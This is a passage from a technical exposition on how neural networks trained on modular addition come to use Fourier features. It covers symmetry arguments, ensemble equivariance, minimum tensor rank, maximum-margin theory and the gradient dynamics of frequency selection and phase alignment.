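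Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam is sensitive to rotations. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists gradient descent with momentum as commuting with every rotation of the inputs, provided the initial weights are Gaussian and any weight penalty uses the Euclidean norm. A rotation can turn the one-hot coordinates of the input *a* into cosine and sine coordinates. Gradient descent would then learn the same function from either encoding, with the same probabilities, so it has no built-in bias toward spikes or waves in the input weights. Rotating the problem does change Adam's training path, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) demonstrates.

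The argument assumes that the network trains on the full table, or on small batches drawn at random from it. A fixed training set with 30% of the pairs generally changes under shifts, so the networks trained on it need not have a symmetric distribution. The distribution is symmetric again if the experimenter draws a new random training set for every seed, because each set is as likely as its shifted copies.

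### What ensembles show

The average output of an ensemble of separately trained networks inherits this symmetry. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves this for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. The proof requires full data augmentation, meaning that the training set contains every transformed copy of every example. The full modular addition table already meets this requirement.

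In their infinite-width limit, a network behaves like a kernel machine whose kernel Θ stays fixed during training. The average output for an input x at time t is

μ_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) Y,

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels, η is the learning rate, and Θ without arguments is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Transforming x has the same effect on Θ(x, X) as reordering the training set, because the kernel doesn't change when both of its inputs undergo the same transformation. The reordering commutes with the matrix Θ, so it can move to the right until it acts on Y. If the labels are invariant, it leaves Y unchanged and μ_t(gx) = μ_t(x). If the labels transform as well, the average output transforms with them. The result holds at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set.

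In one experiment, they trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On random inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%. In another experiment, they trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks assigned the same label as the unrotated image to an average of 15.24 of the 16 orientations, compared with 12.77 for single networks.

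In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) removed the assumption of infinite width. Their theorem also covers compact continuous groups and stochastic gradient descent with random transformations. It mainly requires that the initial weights have a symmetric distribution and that the set of weights the architecture permits be symmetric too. The one-hidden-layer network for modular addition meets both conditions, since its architecture puts no restriction on u, v and w.

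Nordenfors and Flinth tested the second condition on ensembles of 1,000 small image networks, trained on digits in four orientations. Some networks had filters with a symmetric outline, and others had a lopsided outline that violates the condition. On average, the symmetric ensemble gave the same label to 3.97 of the four orientations on digits, and to 3.89 on photographs of objects that were not in its training data. The lopsided ensemble averaged 3.91 and 3.66. They acknowledge that their theory can't fully explain why violating the condition made so little difference.

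The infinite-width result is awkward as an explanation of Fourier features, though, because a network with a frozen kernel doesn't learn features. An ensemble of such networks is still equivariant, and so is an ensemble of untrained networks. Equivariance of the average is therefore compatible with individual networks that have Fourier features, lookup tables or random weights.

### A single run

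Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, extend the ensemble theorem to a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent, but call the result "not very informative for a single model". A single network starts from one set of weights, so its starting point is symmetric only if those weights are. As a substitute for an ensemble, they study averaging the weights from different times in one run, which takes less compute. Their analysis assumes that the run has settled near exactly symmetric weights.

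That assumption is hard to satisfy for modular addition. They call weights symmetric if every move only exchanges hidden neurons. A neuron whose lists u and v both vary has p² different shifted copies, and a network with symmetric weights must contain all of them. At p = 113 that means 12,769 neurons, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 512.

Even exact symmetry throughout training would not by itself produce waves. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which is symmetric, preserves exact symmetry in the weights, so a network that starts as p² shifted copies of one neuron stays that way. The shape of that neuron can still change freely, and the convolution construction showed that almost any shape can support a correct answer.

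Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, asked whether symmetric data constrains a single training run by creating new conserved quantities, which are functions of the weights that stay constant during training. For finite groups and a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, symmetric data creates none for almost all starting weights. With squared error, it can create them in networks whose output is a polynomial in the input, a class that includes Gromov's squaring networks. But the theorem covers quantities conserved for every symmetric dataset, so it doesn't rule out one specific to the addition table.

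### Multiplying all three numbers

The addition table also stays the same when a, b and c are all multiplied by the same nonzero number m. With p = 5 and m = 2, the triple 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4. The consequences come from direct calculation, not a published theorem, and can be checked by hand for p = 5.

Together, shifts and multiplications give the moves

(a, b, c) → (ma + s, mb + t, mc + s + t).

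For prime p, exactly p²(p − 1) ways of relabelling the two inputs and the output preserve the addition table mod p. If three permutations preserve the table, subtracting a suitable constant from each leaves the same map σ, which satisfies σ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b), and so σ(x) = σ(1)x. At p = 5, 100 of the 120³ = 1,728,000 possible relabellings preserve the table.

For a single number, the moves have the form x → mx + s. They act doubly transitively on Z_p, meaning they can take any pair of different numbers to any other such pair. The move with m = (x′ − y′)/(x − y), dividing modulo p, and s = x′ − mx sends x to x′ and y to y′.

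This restricts any matrix that compares the p numbers, such as M(x, y) = Σ_j u_j(x)u_j(y), which sums the products of the input weights over all neurons. If M is unchanged by all the moves, it has the same form as the kernel machine's block A, with one value on the diagonal and another off it. It therefore gives every nonzero frequency equal weight.

Shifts leave the earlier circulant example with first row (4, 2, 1, 1, 2) unchanged, but multiplications do not. Doubling the indices modulo 5 turns the row into (4, 1, 2, 2, 1) and exchanges the eigenvalues 3.618 and 1.382. Averaging the rows obtained by multiplying the indices by m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives (4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), with eigenvalue 10 for the constant list and 2.5 for every nonzero list that sums to zero.

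### Equal chances for frequencies and phases

Relabelling by m moves the weight at x to position mx, which changes a wave's frequency from k to k/m, with the division again modulo p. For p = 5, doubling turns the cosine of frequency 1, (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309), into the cosine of frequency 2, (1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809). Doubling again restores the original list.

A neuron with one frequency and one phase therefore breaks the symmetry of the task. Shifting changes its phase, and multiplying changes its frequency or reverses the sign of its phases. At p = 5, a typical wave neuron has 2 × 25 × 2 = 100 different relabelled copies, one for each move, from two frequencies, 25 combinations of shifts, and two signs. Only a neuron with constant lists is unchanged by every move, and such a neuron is useless for adding.

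The symmetry across seeds gives two predictions for full-data training from exchangeable weights. First, if training leaves a neuron with one dominant frequency, that frequency is equally likely to be any of the (p − 1)/2 nonzero frequencies. Proofs based on a detailed analysis of gradient flow give the same uniform distribution. Second, the phases of u and v each fall in any given arc of width 2π/p with probability 1/p. This is because a shift by one place changes the phase of frequency k by 2πk/p, so the phase distribution repeats every 2π/p. Symmetry doesn't determine how the probability varies within an arc, which is 3.2 degrees wide at p = 113 and 72 degrees at p = 5.

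Morwani and colleagues found that neurons in networks trained with p = 71 were distributed almost uniformly over the 35 frequencies, for both ReLU and squaring activations. This agrees with the prediction but is a stronger result, because frequencies that are equally likely over many seeds need not have equal numbers of neurons within one network. The neurons in a network share a loss, so they can influence one another. A training procedure that always produced five frequencies, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, would be just as symmetric if each frequency appeared in 5/56 of the runs.

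Symmetry does not require all combinations of frequencies to be equally likely. At p = 11 there are five frequencies and ten pairs of them. Multiplication modulo 11 turns {1, 2} into {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {3, 4} and {1, 5}, but never into {1, 3} or the other four pairs. Symmetry makes the pairs within each set of five equally likely, but it does not determine how likely one set is relative to the other.

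The symmetry argument also doesn't explain phase alignment. Shifting a by s and b by t changes the phases α, β and γ of the three lists but leaves α + β − γ unchanged. Multiplying a and b by −1 reverses the sign of α + β − γ, so its distribution over seeds must be symmetric around zero. That distribution could still have a sharp peak at zero, a peak at 180 degrees or no peak at all. Training a network to give the correct answer the *lowest* score is a task with the same symmetries, but its best value of α + β − γ is 180 degrees.

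Symmetry constrains the scores, averaged over seeds, far more than it constrains the weights. Shift symmetry makes the average score of c for the pair (a, b) depend only on a + b − c, and multiplication symmetry makes it equal for all nonzero values of that difference. At p = 5, the 125 average scores therefore reduce to two numbers, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The lookup table's scores have exactly this form. A single network that uses five frequencies gives some wrong answers higher scores than others, but averaging over seeds removes these differences.

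The table collects these results for full-data training from exchangeable initial weights, with an optimiser that treats the numbers alike.

| Property | Fixed by symmetry? |
|---|---|
| The addition table combines only equal frequencies | Yes |
| Relabelled initial weights lead to relabelled final weights | Yes |
| Exactly symmetric weights stay symmetric | Yes |
| All wrong answers have the same score | Only on average over seeds |
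| The matrix M has one value on its diagonal and one off it | Only on average over seeds |
| Each nonzero frequency has an equal share of the neurons | Only on average over seeds |
| The phases of u and v are spread evenly, in steps of 2π/p | Only on average over seeds |
| A neuron's weights form a wave | No |
| A neuron's phases satisfy α + β = γ | No |
| How many frequencies a network uses, and which occur together | No |

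## Minimum rank and maximum margin as added premises

The lookup table and the networks built from shifted copies of an arbitrary neuron need p² neurons, and their weights are large for the margin they achieve. Fourier weights follow from the symmetry if a further requirement rules out such inefficient networks. One candidate is that the network reproduces the addition table with as few neurons as possible. Another is that it achieves the largest margin possible for weights of a given size.

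### The fewest products that make up the table

Counting is easiest for neurons that multiply. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning Words in Groups*, study a network in which neuron j computes u_j(a)v_j(b), so that

score(c) = Σ_j u_j(a) v_j(b) w_j(c).

The Hadamard model is named after the entry-by-entry product of two lists. A squaring network can reproduce it with two neurons per product, paired in the same way as the neurons that store an arbitrary table.

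Each neuron contributes a three-way array with entries u(a)v(b)w(c). The tensor rank of an array is the smallest number of such product arrays that add up to it, so a Hadamard network with m neurons can produce exactly the arrays of rank at most m. Building the addition table from its correct triples takes p² product arrays, but its Fourier expansion takes only p if the weights can be complex.

The table can't be written as a sum of fewer than p products. For a fixed a, it is a p × p permutation matrix, which has rank p, and each product contributes a matrix of rank at most 1.

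With exactly p products, the lists must be Fourier modes. Put the lists v_j in the columns of a matrix V and the lists w_j in the columns of W. The part of the table with first number a is then V D_a Wᵀ, where D_a is diagonal with entries u_j(a). For a = 0 this part is the identity matrix, and for a = 1 it is the inverse of the shift matrix S, so

S⁻¹ = V D_1 D_0⁻¹ V⁻¹.

The columns of V are therefore eigenvectors of the shift, so each is a Fourier mode up to a constant factor. Exchanging the roles of a, b and c gives the same result for u and w. Kruskal's theorem, a general test for the uniqueness of such decompositions, also implies that this one is unique up to the order of the products and the scale of the lists.

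The uniqueness of the decomposition depends on the third index, because a matrix of rank 2 or more can be written as a sum of products u(a)v(b) in infinitely many ways, even with the smallest possible number of terms.

### Three real products per frequency

With real weights, the smallest number of products is (3p − 1)/2, which is 7 for p = 5 and 169 for p = 113. The constant mode takes one product, and each of the (p − 1)/2 nonzero frequencies takes three. The upper bound follows from a proposition of Shutman and colleagues. Three products are enough for each nonzero frequency because combining two rotations of a plane amounts to multiplying two complex numbers, which a well-known trick does with three real multiplications instead of four.

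The lower bound is not in the paper, but it has a short proof. Suppose r real products reproduce the table exactly. The network is linear in each input, so if the inputs are arbitrary lists x and y instead of one-hot vectors, it outputs their cyclic convolution. The lists u_j must span all p dimensions, since otherwise some nonzero x would make the output zero for every y.

The constant list and one cosine list for each frequency make (p + 1)/2 lists, and some (p − 1)/2 of the u_j complete them to a basis. Then some x is orthogonal to these u_j and has inner product 1 with the constant list and with every cosine list. For this x, the (p − 1)/2 neurons with these u_j output zero. All Fourier coefficients of x are nonzero, so convolution with x is invertible, which requires at least p other neurons. The network therefore has at least p + (p − 1)/2 = (3p − 1)/2 neurons.

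The same method shows that each neuron in a smallest real network has a single frequency. If u_1 mixed several frequencies, we could replace the cosine at each of them with u_1's component at that frequency, and choose x so that its inner products with these components are nonzero but add up to zero. The first neuron and (p − 1)/2 others would then output zero, leaving too few neurons for an invertible map. The same argument applies to v and w. A neuron's three lists must also share the same frequency, because products with unequal frequencies would have to cancel one another, so removing them would give a smaller network.

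Minimum rank doesn't force phase alignment, however. An aligned solution exists, with φ running through 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = (4/3) Σ_φ cos(θa + φ) cos(θb + φ) cos(θc + 2φ).

The construction of Shutman and colleagues also uses three products, but in two of them α + β − γ is off by 45 degrees. Multiplying the three amplitudes in each neuron and summing over neurons gives 4.83 for this construction and 4, the smallest possible total, for the aligned solution. Counting neurons doesn't distinguish the two solutions, but limiting the size of the weights does.

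### Low rank in trained networks

Shutman and colleagues trained Hadamard networks on the multiplication tables of several groups, using plain gradient descent and squared error. In one experiment they confined all the weights to a single representation and trained only the corresponding part of the table. Once the number of neurons reached their upper bound, at least one of 20 to 100 runs achieved a very low loss.

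They also trained networks from unrestricted random weights. One of their groups has 32 elements and six real representations that rotate a plane, as a Fourier frequency does. With 64 neurons, the median number devoted to each of the six was three, and the remaining error on them was about the size of rounding error. With 80 neurons, the median was four for five of the representations and three for the sixth. Gradient descent therefore finds the minimum when neurons are scarce but exceeds it when more are available. Morwani and colleagues likewise used more neurons than necessary, training 500 squaring neurons at p = 71, where 212 could reproduce the table exactly.

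The assumption that the network reproduces the table exactly is also stronger than the task requires. In the runs on the 32-element group, networks with 32 neurons had perfect median accuracy, although the loss was 0.013, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ for 80 neurons. For modular addition, a single frequency gives the right answer for every pair, so three products are enough whatever p is. Correct answers alone don't guarantee exact waves either, because a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer correct.

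Shutman and colleagues prove that if every neuron starts with its weights in one representation, gradient descent on the full table keeps them there, and the representations then train independently. They state that no one has proved that randomly initialised networks reach such solutions, even for Z_p.

### The normalised margin

A margin requirement is closer to the goal of classification than a minimum-rank requirement is. The margin on a pair (a, b) is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. It can grow without limit, since doubling all the weights of a squaring network multiplies every score by 8. Morwani and colleagues therefore rescale the weights to norm 1 and take the smallest margin over all p² pairs, which they call the normalised margin.

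They use the L2,3 norm. Write n_j for the ordinary length of all the weights of neuron j taken together, so that n_j² = ‖u_j‖² + ‖v_j‖² + ‖w_j‖². The L2,3 norm is then

(Σ_j n_j³)^(1/3).

A squaring neuron's contribution to the scores grows as n_j³, which matches the exponent 3 in the L2,3 norm. Several smaller copies of a large neuron can therefore replace it without changing the total contribution or the norm.

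Their main theorem says that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, the largest possible normalised margin on the full addition table is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches it, every neuron with nonzero weights has the form

u(a) = λ cos(θa + α), v(b) = λ cos(θb + β), w(c) = λ cos(θc + γ), with α + β = γ,

where θ = 2πk/p for some nonzero frequency k. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

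### Why uniform weighting gives the right bound

The smallest margin is hard to maximise directly, because changing one neuron can alter which pair and which wrong answer determine it. Morwani and colleagues replace it with a weighted average. They assign weights q to the wrong triples (a, b, c′) and average the difference between the correct answer's score and that of c′. The smallest margin can't exceed this average, so no network can have a normalised margin above B(q), the largest average that any network of norm 1 can reach.

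If a network's smallest margin equals a bound of this kind, the network is optimal, and the network and the weighting q together are called a certificate. Every other optimal network must reach the same average and therefore have the same difference on every triple that q includes.

Morwani and colleagues try the uniform weighting because the dataset is symmetric, and then verify that it works. The symmetry also guarantees that no other weighting gives a smaller bound. Applying any of the p²(p − 1) moves that preserve the table to q doesn't change B(q), because relabelling a network leaves its norm unchanged. Since B is a maximum of functions linear in q, its value at an average of weightings is at most the average of its values at those weightings. Averaging q over all the moves therefore can't raise the bound. The moves take any wrong triple to any other, so this average is the uniform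 weighting.

Shifts alone would show that all pairs should have equal weight. Multiplication by a common factor is what makes the wrong answers interchangeable too.

### One neuron and one frequency

The uniform average is a sum of contributions from each neuron. A neuron of size n_j contributes n_j³ times what it would at size 1, and when the network has norm 1, these factors add up to 1. The network's average is therefore at most that of the best single neuron of size 1, and it reaches this bound only if every nonzero neuron is a rescaled best neuron.

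The Fourier transform then turns the average for one neuron into

4/((p − 1)p²) · Σ_k |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(α_k + β_k − γ_k), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2.

This is the earlier formula for a neuron's effect on the full table, except that it compares against the wrong answers instead of all p answers.

The phases don't affect the norm, so the best choice is α_k + β_k = γ_k wherever the amplitudes are nonzero. Let z_k = |û(k)|² + |v̂(k)|² + |ŵ(k)|² be the neuron's total power at frequency k. For a given z_k, the product of the three amplitudes is largest when they are equal, and it is then (z_k/3)^(3/2). The limit on the weights becomes

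Σ_k z_k ≤ p/2,

and the remaining problem is to maximise Σ_k z_k^(3/2).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the maximum is reached when all the power is at one frequency. Dividing the power equally between two frequencies gives 2 · (1/2)^(3/2) = 0.71 of the maximum, and dividing it among all 56 at p = 113 gives 0.13. The spike neurons in the lookup table, which also waste some weight on the constant mode, reach about 0.13, so the whole lookup table has only about 13% of the largest possible normalised margin.

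Symmetry separates the frequencies, but the exponent makes a single frequency better than a mixture. The exponent is 3/2 because the neuron multiplies three lists, while the norm sums their squares. If the neuron multiplied only two lists, the exponent would be 1 and all mixtures of frequencies would be equally good.

### Why the best network uses every frequency

So far the argument has only maximised an average. It remains to combine the best neurons so that every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. Morwani and colleagues do this by giving every candidate answer a score proportional to

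Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each cosine expands into four products of sines and cosines, and each product takes two squaring neurons, so the network that completes the certificate has eight neurons per frequency and 4(p − 1) in total. For every wrong answer, the cosines sum to −1/2 over all frequencies, so all wrong answers tie. The paper's appendix gives this sum as 0, but the proof depends only on the tie.

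Six neurons per frequency are enough, for instance with α = 60j, β = 240j and γ = 300j degrees for j = 0 to 5. Direct expansion shows that all the unwanted terms cancel. The total width is then 3(p − 1), which is smaller than the stated width.

At p = 113, a single frequency gives a margin of 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015 of the correct answer's score. Equal weight on all 56 frequencies raises this relative margin to 56.5/56, or about 1.009. At the same L2,3 norm, using every frequency makes the margin about 650 times larger.

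The average margin is the same in both cases. With one frequency, the 112 wrong answers have an average score of −1/112, which again gives an average margin of 1.009. Extra frequencies shift margin from wrong answers that score far below the correct one to those that score close to it, which determine the minimum.

The tie also explains why an optimal network must use every frequency. In any such network, all wrong answers to a pair have the same score, and the correct answer's score is higher by γ*. The scores are therefore γ* times the addition table, apart from terms that don't depend on c. The table's Fourier expansion contains every frequency, and a single-frequency neuron can supply only the term for its own frequency.

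### Tests at p = 23 and p = 71

Morwani and colleagues trained their squaring network at p = 71 by gradient descent on the full table, with a cross-entropy loss and an L2,3 penalty of 10⁻⁴. The normalised margin approached the predicted maximum of 0.00046. The network's nearly pure waves and even use of all 35 frequencies also agree with the theorem. Edelman and colleagues report that the margin also approached its predicted value at p = 23, where the formula gives 0.0026.

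Both experiments penalised the same norm as the theorem uses. They show that gradient descent can come close to the optimum under that norm, but they don't test whether ordinary weight decay has the same effect on squaring networks. For ReLU neurons, which the theorem doesn't cover, training with an ordinary L2 penalty gave shares of power at the strongest frequency that were concentrated around 0.9.

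### Adding more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) extend the margin analysis to sums of k numbers modulo p in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*. They use the L2,k+1 norm and require at least 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons. This is the familiar 4(p − 1) for k = 2 and 16(p − 1) for k = 3, or 1,792 neurons for k = 3 at p = 113. Each hidden neuron again corresponds to a specific Fourier spectrum, and they observe similar computations in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers.

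The one-neuron calculation suggests that concentrating power on one frequency matters more when the network adds more numbers. If the network adds k numbers and its neurons raise their total input to the power k, only the product of all k input lists with the output list remains after averaging, and the exponent 3/2 becomes (k + 1)/2. Splitting the power equally between two frequencies then gives 71% of the maximum for two numbers, 50% for three and 35% for four.

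### How much depends on the norm and the training

The conclusion that every frequency occurs depends on which norm is fixed. In squaring networks that give each of F frequencies the same number of equally large neurons, the margin at a fixed L2,3 norm is proportional to the relative margin. At a fixed L2 norm, which ordinary weight decay penalises, it is proportional to the relative margin divided by √F, because many small neurons contribute less than a few large ones with the same total squared length.

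The difference can reverse the ranking. One example at p = 113 uses the 28 frequencies that are squares modulo 113. By a classical formula for sums over squares, their cosines add up to either 2.41 or −2.91 at wrong answers.

| Frequencies used | Relative margin | Relative margin / √F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 28 | 0.914 | 0.173 |
| 56 | 1.009 | 0.135 |

The network with all 56 frequencies has the largest margin in the L2,3 norm, but in the L2 norm a network with 28 frequencies has a margin 28% larger than it does. A network that keeps only some frequencies may therefore have a good margin under a different norm. Morwani and colleagues choose the exponent 3 because it lets them combine the best neurons freely. For other exponents they can work out the best sizes for the neurons, but they can't combine them as freely as their certificate requires.

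Training is also linked to the maximum margin only in a limit. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that if weights minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty, their normalised margin approaches the maximum as the penalty's strength goes to zero. The theorem applies to global minimisers, which gradient descent may not find, and training with a penalty of fixed strength does not reach the limit.

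If a network like this is trained without a penalty and its loss gets low enough, the direction of its weights tends towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Morwani and colleagues note that such a point need not have the largest margin. There is a proof that infinitely wide networks whose output grows as the square of the weights converge to the global maximum under a particular initialisation. The proof doesn't cover a squaring network, because its output grows as the cube of the weights.

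Convergence is also slow because the gradient shrinks exponentially once the network's answers are right. To compensate, Morwani and colleagues doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, over 40,000 steps. An account of the final margin doesn't explain why waves appear at a particular stage of training.

The maximum-margin argument also doesn't cover every network in which Fourier features appear. Gromov obtained sinusoidal weights with a squared-error loss, which pulls the scores towards fixed targets instead of rewarding an ever larger margin. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, while the certificate weights all pairs equally. The symmetries that justify this weighting generally don't preserve a random subset of pairs, so a different network could have the largest margin on the training data.

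## How gradient descent settles each neuron on one frequency

The maximum-margin argument describes a possible end point of training. Checking whether gradient descent moves toward it requires tracking the weights from their random start, which is easiest while they are small.

With weights near zero, every score is near zero, and the network gives each of the p answers a probability of about 1/p. On a training pair, the cross-entropy loss then pushes the correct answer's score up with strength 1 − 1/p and every other score down with strength 1/p. These strengths don't depend on the weights, so a neuron's motion depends only on its own three lists. For a squaring neuron and the full table, u changes at the rate

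du(a)/dt = C · [Σ_b v(b)w(a + b) − (1/p) Σ_b v(b) Σ_c w(c)] − λu(a).

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and C is 2/p² if the loss is an average over all pairs. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² contribute nothing because any two of the three numbers are independent. The first sum multiplies v by a copy of w shifted by a places, so it contains a power of the shift matrix. The second sum is the same for every a, so it affects only the constant mode.

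Wang and colleagues derive this equation for any smooth σ with a second-order term. The Fourier transform turns the shifted sum into a product. For every nonzero frequency k,

dû_k/dt = C ŵ_k conj(v̂_k) − λû_k,

dv̂_k/dt = C ŵ_k conj(û_k) − λv̂_k,

dŵ_k/dt = C û_k v̂_k − λŵ_k,

where conj denotes the complex conjugate. The constant mode has no growth term, so weight decay simply shrinks it.

The equations for frequency k contain no other frequency, so at p = 113 a neuron consists of 56 small systems that don't affect one another. The shift symmetry accounts for this separation, but no frequency has an advantage in the equations, because C and λ are the same in all 56 systems, which differ only in their random starting values.

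### A race between two frequencies

Suppose that at some frequency the three coefficients have the same amplitude z and aligned phases. Without weight decay, and with time measured in units that make C equal to 1, the equations reduce to

dz/dt = z², with the solution z(t) = z(0)/(1 − z(0)t).

Now let one frequency start at 0.10 and another at 0.08.

| Time | First frequency | Second frequency | Ratio |
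|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.38 | 26 |

The frequencies don't interact, but the first one's lead grows because each amplitude z has a relative growth rate equal to z, so the larger amplitude grows proportionally faster. If the equation were dz/dt = z, both amplitudes would grow by the same factor and their ratio would stay at 1.25. The square in dz/dt = z² arises because each of the three lists grows at a rate set by the product of the other two. The product of all three lists also gave the margin problem its exponent of 3/2.

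In the equations, the first amplitude becomes infinite at t = 10, which can't happen in a real network. The equations assume small scores, so they fail before then. How far the first frequency is ahead when they fail depends on the size of the starting weights. Since 1/z falls at the same speed for both frequencies, the difference between their 1/z values stays constant. With starts of 0.001 and 0.0008, the second frequency has reached only 0.004 by the time the first reaches 1, so the ratio is 251 instead of 3.5. Smaller starting weights thus make the equations more accurate and give the first frequency more time to outgrow the second.

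Weight decay can eliminate the weaker frequency. With λ = 0.09 the equation becomes dz/dt = z(z − 0.09), so the first frequency still grows while the second shrinks toward zero. At t = 20 the first is at 0.23 and the second at 0.05. Both would grow with λ = 0.05, and both would shrink toward zero with λ = 0.12.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the equations, weight decay has the same effect as slowing time equally for every frequency, so it can't change the order in which they become infinite. With decay, a frequency that would otherwise become infinite at time s does so only if s is less than C/λ. In the example that limit is 11.1, so the frequency with a time of 10 still becomes infinite and the one with a time of 12.5 does not.

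Their experiment with corrupted labels shows this filtering. Most of the network's 2,000 hidden neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew had most of their power at one frequency. Correctly labelled pairs drove nearly all of that growth. At one intermediate strength of weight decay, the network generalised well and ignored the wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the simplified equations predict which frequency becomes dominant in each neuron. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on the full table for p = 7, using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and ran the equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. With three frequencies available, guessing would have been right about a third of the time. This is a good result for equations that ignore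 all interaction between neurons, although p = 7 is a very small case.

### How the phases align

A neuron's phases start out random. Write A, B and G for the amplitudes of û_k, v̂_k and ŵ_k, and δ for the misalignment α + β − γ of their phases. The equations give

dδ/dt = −C sin δ · (BG/A + AG/B + AB/G).

The bracket is always positive, so δ moves towards zero from every starting value except exactly 180 degrees, which has probability zero. The amplitudes grow at a rate proportional to cos δ. If a frequency starts with a misalignment of more than 90 degrees, its amplitudes therefore shrink at first and grow only once the misalignment falls below 90 degrees.

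Without weight decay, the product A·B·G·sin δ also stays constant. If the amplitudes A, B and G are equal and all double, sin δ must fall to an eighth of its value, so a neuron that started with δ at 90 degrees is then within about 7 degrees of alignment. The phases therefore nearly align before the weights have grown much. This explains the relation that Gromov measured, which the symmetry of the task does not determine.

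*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves this for squaring networks in which both inputs share one list, u = v, so that alignment means γ = 2α. The theorem assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the full table, and that each neuron starts with a single frequency, random phases and the same small amplitude κ in both layers. The misalignment then falls below any fixed tolerance in a time of order 1/(pκ), while the weights are still of order κ. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, input phases that start uniform stay uniform, and each output phase ends at exactly twice the input phase.

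A companion theorem states that the other frequencies stay negligible during this stage. But each neuron starts with only one frequency, so the theorem shows that a neuron keeps its frequency, not how it acquires one. A corollary addresses selection: if all frequencies start with identical amplitudes and random phases, then with high probability the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate in a time of order log p/(pκ), up to smaller factors. The paper describes this as a lottery in which each frequency's ticket consists of its starting amplitude and misalignment.

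In a real network, frequencies differ in both starting amplitude and phase alignment. In numerical solutions of the equations with three equal amplitudes, a frequency whose amplitudes start at 0.10 has them diverge to infinity at t = 10.0 if its phases are aligned, at 10.9 if δ is 60 degrees, at 12.1 if it is 90 degrees and at 14.6 if it is 120 degrees. For an aligned frequency that starts at 0.08, the amplitudes diverge at 12.5. A frequency misaligned by 90 degrees therefore still diverges slightly before an aligned one if its starting amplitude is 25% larger.

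### Convergence from random weights

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves the strongest result on selection, for squaring networks trained on the complete table of any finite group. The networks have separate lists u, v and w that start in random directions. Training rescales all three lists to length 1 after each small step, and a fixed small factor a keeps the scores near zero. In the limit of infinite time, each neuron converges with probability 1 to a single nontrivial irreducible representation and its conjugate. For Z_p with odd p, this means one nonzero frequency with aligned phases.

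The proof uses an energy for each neuron, which for Z_p is proportional to the neuron's contribution to the average margin. Gradient flow performs gradient ascent on each neuron's energy separately. Because the lists have fixed norm, a frequency can gain power only if others lose it.

The climb can stall at a mixture of frequencies. If all three lists divide their power equally between two aligned frequencies, neither frequency gains on the other, although the energy is only 71% of its maximum. This mixture is unstable, because any small difference in their power grows until one frequency has all of it. The proof shows that every stopping point other than an aligned single representation either has an unstable direction like this or can attract only exceptional starting weights. In both cases, the starting weights that lead there have probability zero.

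The theorem uses a simplified loss that treats the scores as if they stayed close to zero. The paper bounds the squared distance between a neuron's simplified path and its true path by

a · (exp(c·a√p·t/M) − 1),

where M is the number of neurons and c is a constant. The neurons move at a speed proportional to a/M. If one makes a smaller and trains for correspondingly longer, the exponential stays the same while the factor in front of it shrinks. From almost any start, a small enough a should therefore bring the true path as close to a single frequency as one likes. The bound gives no guarantee about later training, when the scores are large. For that stage the paper freezes the lists, ties all neurons to a common scale and trains only the scale. If the frozen network already ranks every correct answer first, the scale grows at least logarithmically and the loss goes to zero. In ordinary training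 nobody freezes the lists, so the waves could in principle change again.

For commutative groups of odd order, such as Z_p, the paper also derives the distribution of the winning frequency and phase when the two inputs share one list. The frequency is uniform over the nonzero frequencies, and the phase is uniform over the whole circle and independent of the frequency. Symmetry alone makes the frequencies equally likely, but it only guarantees that the phase distribution is unchanged by shifts of 2π/p. The stronger result holds because the starting weights point in a random direction, which has no preferred phase at any frequency, and the small-weight equations are the same for every phase.

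A second theorem gives rates for the competition between frequencies when all phases are already aligned and the starting amplitudes match across layers. The neuron then settles on the frequency with the largest starting amplitude, and the time this takes grows only logarithmically as the gap to the next largest shrinks. The earlier corollary instead assumes equal amplitudes and unequal phases. When both vary, the convergence theorem guarantees that the neuron settles on one frequency, but neither the second theorem nor the corollary determines which one.

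Sharing one list has a visible effect on the scores. When the phases are evenly spread and all frequencies occur equally often, the score of c is a constant plus a multiple of

2 · 1[c = a + b] + 1[c = 2a] + 1[c = 2b],

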